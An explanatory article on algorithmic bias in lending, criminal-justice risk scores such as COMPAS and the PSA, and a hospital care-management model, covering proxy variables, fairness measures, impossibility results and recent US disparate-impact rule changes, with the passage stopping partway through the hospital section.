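# Algorithmic bias in lending, criminal justice and health care: training data, proxy variables and mandated equity reviews

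## How bias enters an automated decision and how it is measured

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer system treats groups of people, such as racial groups or men and women, that unfairly disadvantages one of them. The term covers simple points-based scores as well as machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, courts and prisons to estimate who will be arrested again after release, and hospitals to choose patients for extra care. Bias can arise without anyone intending it. Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argued that a model may inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers or reflect biases common in society, and that some of the useful regularities it discovers are really old patterns of exclusion.

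Training data are the past records a model learns from. The label is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict, such as loan default, rearrest or medical cost. A protected group consists of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, that the law bars as a basis for discrimination.

### The routes by which bias enters

A hypothetical lender has made small personal loans for ten years, with loan officers deciding each application. It now wants a model that gives each applicant a score, the estimated chance of default. Its engineers gather the old applications and choose income, length of credit history, postcode and school as inputs. They choose a label, fit the model to most of the records, test it on the rest and pick a cut-off score above which the lender will refuse a loan. The applicants belong to two racial groups, A and B.

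*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) identifies six sources of harm, from data collection through to a model's use. Suresh and Guttag object to the common phrase "biased data" because it groups together problems that need different fixes.

Lending records can reflect unequal past treatment even when every entry is accurate. Suppose employers in the lender's town long kept group B out of steady jobs. Group B then has lower recorded incomes and more defaults. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias. Cleaning the data will not remove it, because it remains even with perfect sampling and measurement. Whether the lender should act on the pattern is a moral and legal question.

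The training data may also contain too few examples of a group. If group B makes up 5% of applicants, even a representative sample of 1,000 records contains only about 50 of its members, so the model's estimates for them will be less reliable. A lender that found its early customers through a smartphone app will also have few records of older and poorer people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. Testing that reports only overall accuracy can hide this weakness. When group B is 5% of applicants and group A is the rest, a model that is correct for 90% of group A and 60% of group B is still correct for 88.5% of all applicants.

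Measurements can also be less accurate for one group, which by itself can keep most of its members from getting loans. Suppose half the applicants in each group are good payers, and a long credit file classifies applicants correctly 90% of the time, but a short file only 60%. Of 100 people with long files, 50 look like good payers, and 45 of those repay. Of 100 people with short files, 50 also look like good payers, but only 30 of those repay. A lender that requires at least an 80% chance of repayment will lend to the 50 people with long files who look like good payers and to nobody with a short file. If most people in group B have short files, the group gets few loans, although it has the same proportion of good payers.

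Unlike the noise in that example, errors can also be biased in one direction. Suresh and Guttag describe factory workers whom managers watch more closely than others. The managers find more of these workers' mistakes, which then seems to justify the closer watching. A lender that pursues late payers harder in some districts will likewise record more late payments there. Even a correct measurement can mean different things in different groups. A year without any borrowing might signal hardship in group A and a custom of saving in group B. A single formula for everyone will then fit the larger group, or possibly neither, a fault that Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias.

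The label may misstate the real goal. The lender cares about money it never gets back, but loans last for years, so the engineers choose an outcome they can observe sooner, such as being at least 30 days late in the first year. Suppose 10 of every 100 borrowers in each group never repay in full. More people in group B have irregular wages, and 25 of every 100 borrowers in that group fall 30 days behind, compared with 15 of every 100 in group A. The model will rate group B as a much worse risk, even though the lender loses the same share of loans in both groups.

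Collecting more records does not correct a faulty label. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles too often, and she reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a model that rates female job candidates low. He also collects more records of women, but nothing changes because his label is the rating that human assessors gave, which differs from the candidates' actual ability. In the paper's notation, a sampling step *s* determines whose records enter the data, and a measuring step *t* turns the true outcome *Y* into the recorded label *Ŷ*. Collecting more data changes *s* but not *t*, so if the fault lies in *t*, the new records have it too.

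A lender can observe repayment only for the applicants it approved, just as a court can observe rearrest after release only for the people it released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The missing outcomes can distort a model in either direction. Suppose loan officers approved group B applicants only when they made an exceptional impression in person, and never recorded that impression. Group B's borrowers will then have repaid unusually well, and the model will overestimate how likely later group B applicants are to repay. If the officers instead refused everyone from certain streets, the model has no repayment data for those streets and extrapolates from elsewhere. In both cases, the lender cannot tell from its own records how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

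Bias can enter after the engineers have finished, through the people who use the score. Loan officers may accept a bad score for applicants in group B but overrule it for applicants in group A whom they find persuasive. A manager may use a score for default to set interest rates, though nobody tested it for that task. Suresh and Guttag call such mismatches deployment bias. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, still uses the category and includes in it systems that drift from assisting staff to deciding on their own. The *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which the US Justice Department issued with other federal agencies, similarly warned that developers do not always understand the settings in which others will use their systems.

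### Two kinds of proxy variable

A proxy variable is a recorded quantity that stands in for another. An outcome proxy replaces what the model is meant to predict, as when "thirty days late" stands in for "never repaid", or arrest stands in for crime. It introduces bias when it tracks the real outcome less accurately in one group than in another. A group proxy, such as postcode or school, reveals at least roughly who belongs to a protected group. It lets a model use race indirectly even after engineers have removed the race column.

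A model can still discriminate on race after the obvious precaution of removing the race column from its data. Stanford's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text, describes the belief that it can't as the "folk theory" of fair machine learning. Some arithmetic shows why this belief is wrong.

Suppose the lender first builds a model that imitates its loan officers, so that the label is "approved". The officers favoured group A, approving 60% of its applicants and 30% of group B's. They ignored postcode, but the two groups live in different places.

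| Postcode | Group A: approved / applied | Group B: approved / applied | Everyone: approved / applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 480 / 800 | 60 / 200 | 540 / 1,000 |
| South | 120 / 200 | 240 / 800 | 360 / 1,000 |
| Total | 600 / 1,000 | 300 / 1,000 | 900 / 2,000 |

The engineers remove race from the data but keep postcode. In the records, 54% of northern applicants and 36% of southern applicants got a loan, so the model gives every northerner a 54% chance of approval and every southerner a 36% chance. The average score is 50.4% for group A and 39.6% for group B. Postcode had no bearing on the officers' decisions, and it lowers group B's scores only because it is correlated with race.

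A cut-off widens the gap. If the lender approves only people who score above 50%, it approves everyone in the north (800 people from group A and 200 from group B) and no one in the south. The officers approved group B at half the rate of group A, but a lender using the model approves it at a quarter of the rate, even though the model has no race column.

Deleting postcode as well achieves little if school remains and the schools are divided by group in the same way. Together, the two columns predict an applicant's group more accurately than either does alone. A northern postcode alone makes it 80% likely that an applicant belongs to group A. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B also attended a northern school, and school and postcode are unrelated within each group, then someone with both the northern postcode and the northern school belongs to group A with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04),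 or about 94%. An auditor can check for this by trying to predict race from the remaining columns. The more accurate the prediction, the more of race's influence those columns can carry.

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone concluded that blocking information about protected categories will rarely protect the groups concerned. This creates a legal conflict, Cofone noted, because a lender must ignore race to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact. To resolve the conflict, Cofone proposed altering the training data before the model learns from them.

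### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait or a close proxy for it. A lender does this if it deducts points for membership of group B, or if it singles out a postcode in order to keep group B away. Disparate impact means a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group more than others and that its user cannot justify, whatever the intent. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, summarised disparate treatment as "formal" and "intentional", and disparate impact as "unjustified" and "avoidable".

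Whether a disparity is avoidable matters a good deal for models, because engineers can usually build several of about the same accuracy. A less discriminatory alternative is another model or rule that serves the same legitimate purpose with a smaller disparity. If the lender could drop the school column, predict default just as well and approve more of group B, the model without that column would be a less discriminatory alternative. The search for such an alternative is the last step of the three-step test that US courts have used in disparate impact cases.

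The federal government recently abandoned the disparate-impact doctrine in lending. The credit regulation used to contain an "effects test", which prohibited neutral-looking practices that did disproportionate harm, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that removed the test, effective 21 July 2026. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* now includes the Bureau's view that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. It is unclear whether courts will read the statute the same way, according to the law firm guide Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The ban on disparate treatment in lending remains in force.

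### Measures of fairness

Researchers have proposed many ways to measure unfairness, and Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology" among them. The common measures are all calculated from counts of how predictions compared with outcomes. The lender normally can't complete such a count because it sees repayment only from applicants it approved, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose that, as an experiment, it scores 200 new applicants, lends to all of them regardless of score, and waits to see who defaults.

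| Model's prediction and actual outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, repaid | 45 | 36 |
| Low risk, defaulted | 5 | 4 |
| High risk, repaid | 30 | 36 |
| High risk, defaulted | 20 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the model predicts. Here 25 of 100 people in group A defaulted and 28 of 100 in group B, so the base rates are 25% and 28%.

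A model is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto describe this as a 7 out of 10 being a 7 out of 10 "whoever you are". The lender's model is calibrated. Among people it rated low risk, 5 of 50 in group A and 4 of 40 in group B defaulted, which is 10% in each group. Among those it rated high risk, 20 of 50 in group A and 24 of 60 in group B defaulted, which is 40% in each.

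The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags as high risk. In group A, 75 people repaid and the model had flagged 30 of them, a rate of 40%. In group B, 72 repaid and it had flagged 36, a rate of 50%. Reliable payers in group B were therefore more likely to be wrongly refused than those in group A, even though the model's scores mean the same thing in both groups.

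The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model fails to flag. The model missed 5 of the 25 defaulters in group A, or 20%, and 4 of the 28 in group B, or about 14%. These errors also favour group A, whose defaulters more often get a loan.

Calibration concerns how often an outcome occurs among people with a given score, while both error rates concern how often the model is wrong among people with a given outcome, so one model can meet the first standard and fail the others. When base rates differ, a model usually cannot have both calibration and equal false positive rates. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, questioned whether that is a real dilemma and argued against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Which error does more harm depends on what follows from a flag. In decisions about loans or release from custody, a false positive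 harms the person flagged, but when a flag brings extra medical care, the person harmed is the one the model failed to flag. Priorities also differ between the people who use a system and the people subject to it. Suresh and Guttag observe that police may care most about a low false negative rate, and the communities they police about a low false positive rate.

The impact ratio, or adverse impact ratio, is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by a comparison group's rate. It can be calculated without data on what happened after the decisions. If the lender follows the model, it approves 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B, so the ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8.

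The usual threshold for that number, the four-fifths rule, comes from the hiring guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978). Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, but not a rate above four-fifths. The lender's ratio is exactly four-fifths, and one fewer approval in group B would lower it to 0.78. The rule concerns employment, but auditors also apply it to lending and other fields.

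The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant. Statistical significance depends heavily on sample size. If a lender's true approval rates were equal, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 50% against 40% in about 16 of every 100 samples with 100 people in each group. With 1,000 people in each group, the same percentages would still give a ratio of 0.8, but chance would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 samples. The ratio can also be close to 1 when refusal rates differ greatly. A lender that approves 98% of group A and 96% of group B has a ratio of 0.98, yet it refuses group B twice as often.

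The legal standing of the rule is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC then made plans to withdraw the hiring guidelines, with a projected effective date of January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review article stresses that disparate impact in employment is also written into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which the agency cannot repeal. Private plaintiffs and states can still enforce it.

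### Bias audits and impact assessments

A bias audit measures how a system's outputs or errors differ between groups. How much an auditor can measure depends on access. A list of decisions with each person's group is enough to calculate an impact ratio, but not to tell whether the decisions were correct. To measure calibration and error rates, the auditor also needs data on what happened to people afterwards, and selective labels limit what can be learned from those data. With the training data, the auditor can look for thin samples, badly measured columns and a poor label. With the model itself, or just the ability to send it applications, the auditor can change one field at a time and see how the score changes, or submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Finding a less discriminatory alternative usually takes both the model and the data, since someone has to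 build and test the rival versions. Often the lender never recorded race, so the auditor first has to estimate it, typically from surname and address, which introduces further errors.

An impact assessment is a documented review of a system's likely harms and safeguards, usually written before the system is used and then updated. It covers matters that ratios don't measure, such as why the lender chose "30 days late" as its label, what loan officers will do with the score, and how a refused applicant can challenge the result. The assessors need design documents and the cooperation of staff, but they can do much of the work without data or the model. They can therefore start before launch, when there are no live outputs to examine and the label is still easy to change. Working without data also makes it easy to fill the assessment with untested assurances. A claim that the label is sound remains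 an assertion until somebody compares the label with actual losses, which requires the same data an auditor would need.

Some laws and regulators require equity reviews, which may be bias audits, impact assessments or revalidations. A revalidation checks whether a score already in use still predicts what it should. The value of a mandated review depends heavily on the access that comes with it. If a rule required the invented lender to publish its impact ratio each year, the lender would report 0.8 but would not have to report the 36 people in group B whom the model rated high risk and who repaid in full.

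## COMPAS, a risk score used in Florida courts

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that scores criminal defendants for their risk of recidivism, or reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an account of a 2016 investigation by the US news organisation ProPublica. Each defendant received separate scores from 1 to 10 for recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court. COMPAS labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

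Staff filled in a questionnaire with the defendant, usually within a day of the person being jailed, and took some of the answers from official records. The questionnaire has 137 items, but most concern a person's needs and don't count toward the risk score, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*. The formula is a trade secret. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores and judges, researchers who tried to reconstruct it concluded that it adds up weighted factors much as a simple regression does. Criminal risk scores generally leave out race but include age, and Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white ones, so age can act as a proxy for race. In Broward County, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high score, after ProPublica adjusted for criminal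 history and other factors.

### ProPublica's analysis and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whose assessment came before trial. Its reporters matched these people by name and date of birth to court records up to 1 April 2016. They found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people. In it, they flagged people with medium or high scores, because Northpointe wrote in its guide that supervision agencies paid more attention to those scores than to low ones.

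| COMPAS rating and outcome within two years | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Low, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Medium or high, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Medium or high, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 Black people and 349 of 1,488 white people, for false positive rates of 44.8% and 23.5%. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants, at 47.7%, than for Black defendants, at 28.0%. When the reporters counted only high scores as a flag, the false positive rates fell to 16% and 5%, but the ratio between them grew. The reporters concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

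Northpointe replied that its scores were equally predictive for both groups, based on positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. By ProPublica's own counts, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest, so a judge could read a flag much the same way for either group. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calls equal PPV "predictive parity". She found that COMPAS roughly met this standard at the cut-off ProPublica used and at higher ones, and that its ten-point scores were approximately calibrated. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica compared error rates by race but left out overall accuracy, which was similar for the two groups.

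ProPublica's data contained a mistake that neither side noticed. To follow everyone for two years, ProPublica needed to exclude people who received their scores after 1 April 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that it had excluded those with no new arrest but kept 998 who had one. Removing them lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. PPV falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, so the scores look less reliable than either side had believed, and the gap between the two groups is slightly wider. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest. The false negative rates barely change, because the 998 people had much the same scores as the others who were rearrested. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds after the correction. Northpointe's critique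 used the same faulty file, as did a rejoinder by two criminologists and a court administrator.

### Why the measures conflict

Both sides had calculated correctly from the counts they used. Chouldechova showed why their findings could hold together, using an identity that links four quantities for any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is the base rate. The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the score correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. Since PPV is the share of flags that are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying these two expressions gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the FPR.

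Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.65 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 40%. In the group with the higher base rate, 500 people reoffend and the score correctly flags 325 of them. Since those 325 make up 65% of all flags, the score flags 500 people in total, 175 of them wrongly. Those 175 are 35% of the 500 people who don't reoffend. In the other group, the score correctly flags 260 of the 400 people who reoffend and flags 400 people in total. The 140 wrong flags are about 23% of the 600 people who don't reoffend. The score identifies the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its flags are equally reliable, yet people who don't reoffend are about 1.5 times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate.

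In Chouldechova's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Any score with equal PPV in those two groups must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates or both. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping PPV equal, would require the false negative rate for Black defendants to rise from 28% to about 70%. The score would then miss most of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest. She thought it might sometimes be better to give up equal PPV, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group. A court that explicitly set cut-offs by race would be engaging in disparate treatment.

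The false positive rate is 21 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. If a flag added 12 months to a defendant's sentence, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants with no new arrest. Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

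In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem for probability scores without a cut-off. It involves three conditions. The scores must be calibrated within each group. People who have the outcome must receive the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do not have it. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

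Algebra shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members without the outcome, and y the average score of its members with it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so p = (1 − p)x + py, or p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If y is less than 1, then p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y), which is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If y equals 1, x must be 0, and the prediction is perfect.

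Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but they don't guarantee it. Giving everyone the same score would then meet them, but it wouldn't separate higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only when prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The theorem covers any method of assigning probabilities, including a judge's own estimates, so replacing COMPAS with human judgement would not remove the conflict.

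### Rearrest as a label

ProPublica and Northpointe both used new arrests to judge whether a score had been right. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but nobody can observe that directly, so arrest serves as an outcome proxy, much as medical cost can stand in for medical need. Arrests miss many crimes. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives had probably reoffended without being arrested.

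Missed crimes distort comparisons between groups when police catch one group's offenders more often than the other's. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest half of the reoffenders in group A and three-quarters of those in group B. The rearrest rates are then 20% and 30%. A score trained on arrests will rate group B as riskier, and an auditor who compares the scores with later arrests will find them calibrated. But a score that predicts a 30% chance of arrest implies a 60% chance of reoffending in group A, where half of reoffenders escape arrest, and a 40% chance in group B.

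Unequal policing also affects the inputs, since most scores count prior arrests or convictions. A person from a heavily policed area will have a longer record than someone elsewhere who committed the same offences. Adding the person's neighbourhood to the model can make this bias worse. Of two people with equally long records, the one from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes but is more likely to be arrested again, so a model that predicts arrest will give that person the higher score. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, advise leaving out an input when, with the other inputs held fixed, it is related to the label (here, arrest) in one direction and to the true outcome (offending) in the other.

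The evidence that arrests overstate Black offending is strongest for drug crime. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) cite research that Black people are more than twice as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences, although surveys suggest that white people are at least as likely to use or sell drugs. They also tested how hidden reoffending could affect the COMPAS results. They assumed that Black and white defendants in Broward County had reoffended at the same rate, and that the whole difference in rearrest came from white reoffenders whom police had missed. Applying their formulas to ProPublica's counts puts the true white false positive rate between about 5% and 29%, depending on how COMPAS had rated the missed offenders, compared with 45% for Black defendants. The true white false negative rate would be between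 about 37% and 60%, compared with 28% for Black defendants. The error rates would therefore have differed even if both groups had reoffended at the same rate. The data cannot show whether the assumption is true.

For violent crime, the error may be in the opposite direction. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim. Police made an arrest in 56% of cases with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was wide for robbery (36% against 19%) and small for murder (73% against 67%) and rape (27% against 25%). Much of the overall gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, where 89% of recorded offenders in simple assaults were Black, only 26% of those assaults led to an arrest.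 In and around Nashville, 57% of those offenders were Black and 54% of the assaults led to an arrest. In each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. These figures cover only crimes that police knew about and depend on victims' descriptions of offenders who were never caught.

The most direct estimate of the size of the error comes from Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*. They calculated four publicly documented risk scores for 10,000 people with criminal records in Harris County, Texas. COMPAS was not among them because its formula is secret. Black people scored higher than white people of the same sex and similar age and arrest history, by 0.5 to 2.8% of each scale's range. The researchers then estimated how many offences people had committed, including those that led to no arrest, by dividing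 arrests for each type of crime by the chance that such a crime leads to one. They took that chance from a national survey of self-reported offending for drug offences and drunk driving, and from a survey of victims for property, violent and sexual crimes. When they matched people on estimated offending instead of arrests, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.0% of the scale.

The larger gap persisted when the researchers varied their assumptions, but they calculated it from partly simulated records. They applied national arrest rates to a single county and had to guess how undetected crimes were spread among individuals. They found no similar increase for Hispanic people, but their data on this group were poor.

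COMPAS's general score is meant to predict any new misdemeanour or felony, and most arrests are for lesser offences. The evidence on drugs is therefore more relevant to that score than the evidence on violence, and it suggests that the score overstates the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones. Nobody has measured the size of this error in Broward County. The separate violence score may have a smaller error, or one in the opposite direction.

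### What judges do with scores

A biased score harms defendants only if it changes decisions. Barenstein noted that it was unclear how much judges relied on such scores when setting bail, though there is better evidence from other states.

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the score led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But these changes offset one another, and Zilka and colleagues summarise the result as no net change in incarceration or crime and no evidence of a change in racial disparities. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) recounts that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. According to Dyevre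 and Shahvaroughi, race also predicted when judges departed from the score's advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) concludes from the Virginia study that a fairer score can still lead to unfair sentences.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but there would have been slightly more reoffending. Young defendants would have received longer sentences relative to older ones. These results are less certain than their other findings because the simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

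The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges soon after an arrest. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate the risk of missing court, of committing a new crime and of committing a new violent crime. A local formula then turns the ratings into a bail recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers including Kosuke Imai gave the judge the PSA in a randomly chosen half of cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from this trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

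The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases decided without the PSA and 75.5% of cases decided with it. The share of defendants released without having to deposit money hardly changed, from 74.8% to 74.4%. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions, but some sign that the PSA led the judge to treat women more leniently and men it rated as risky more strictly.

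To find out whether decisions became more accurate with the PSA, the researchers had to work around the problem of selective labels. They could count the people who offended after the judge released them, but they could not count needless bail orders directly. The number of needless orders equals the number of people who would stay out of trouble if released, minus the number whom the judge released and who did so. The first number is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same with and without the PSA, so it cancels out when the researchers compare the two sets of cases.

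On this measure, the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Automatically following its recommendations would have led to significantly more errors about missed court dates and new violent crime than leaving the decisions to the judge alone. The recommendations were too harsh, calling for cash bail in more than a third of cases. The judge imposed it in a quarter of cases when working without them.

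A second trial, in four Utah counties, suggests a larger effect. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 people whose judges decided on bail from paper files, without a hearing. The judges were much stricter than the PSA, which recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases. They granted such release in 18.3% of cases when they did not see the PSA and 23.6% when they did. Of the people they released, about 12% had a new arrest or citation within two years in the cases without the PSA and 13% in those with it. These are raw figures, and release here means only that the judge did not require cash, since some defendants stayed in jail for other reasons. The difference of five percentage points in release rates is unlikely to be due to chance in a randomized comparison this large. The two trials suggest that a score's effect depends on whether it is more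 lenient or more severe than the judges who receive it.

Imai and colleagues also question the purpose of such scores. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but a judge needs to know what difference bail would make. Some high-risk people would offend with or without bail, and bail could make others more likely to offend. A score that identified the people whose offences bail would prevent could lead to quite different decisions, but the researchers have not built one.

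Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research as a whole that risk scores have had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing. They found little sign that judges follow scores blindly. A pooled analysis of 22 studies found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had serious weaknesses.

### Scores compared with unaided judges

The case for risk scores rests on the errors judges make without them. In a 2018 paper that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review at length, Jon Kleinberg and others built their own machine learning model and compared its predictions with judges' bail decisions. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and holding low-risk people accused of serious ones. Stricter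 judges jailed additional people at every level of risk instead of concentrating on the most dangerous defendants.

In simulations, the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly meant failure to appear in court, which courts record themselves, so the label depends less on policing than rearrest does. The researchers estimated how defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved by looking at similar defendants whom lenient judges had released. They could make this comparison because cases were assigned to judges at random.

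These gains may not carry over to COMPAS or the PSA, because the model was more complex than the scores courts use and nobody used it to make real decisions. Existing pretrial scores predict only moderately well. Given one person who goes on to have the predicted outcome and one who does not, they rate the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ashesh Rambachan later analyzed the same bail data and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting an algorithm decide the kinds of cases in which they made those mistakes improved the results, but letting it decide every case had mixed effects, depending on how one weighed crime against detention.

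Judges can also have information that a score leaves out. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues for letting them overrule a score when the data contain errors or a case has unusual features. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study of 62 judges in which Angelova and colleagues found that some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it. Those judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

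## A hospital programme that used cost to stand for need

Many hospitals and insurers in the United States run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complex health needs. The programmes provide dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help in coordinating treatment. They are expensive and places are limited, so health systems use software to rank patients by predicted need. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the country each year.

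Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the largest of these tools at an academic hospital. Outside researchers rarely get to examine a commercial model, but this team had its inputs, label and scores, as well as the patients' later medical records, so they could check the label against other evidence. Nobody could do that for COMPAS in Broward County, because no record shows who committed the crimes that didn't lead to an arrest.

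The model used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year, as a proxy for need. The hospital automatically marked patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary care doctors and asked them to consider the programme.

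The sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, from 2013 to 2015. All had insurance.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

The model predicted spending well for both groups, so it was calibrated by the usual test. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 per Black patient and $4,995 per white patient. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

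The score was not calibrated for illness, as Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. Their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher, which the researchers equate to a 30% difference in death rates.

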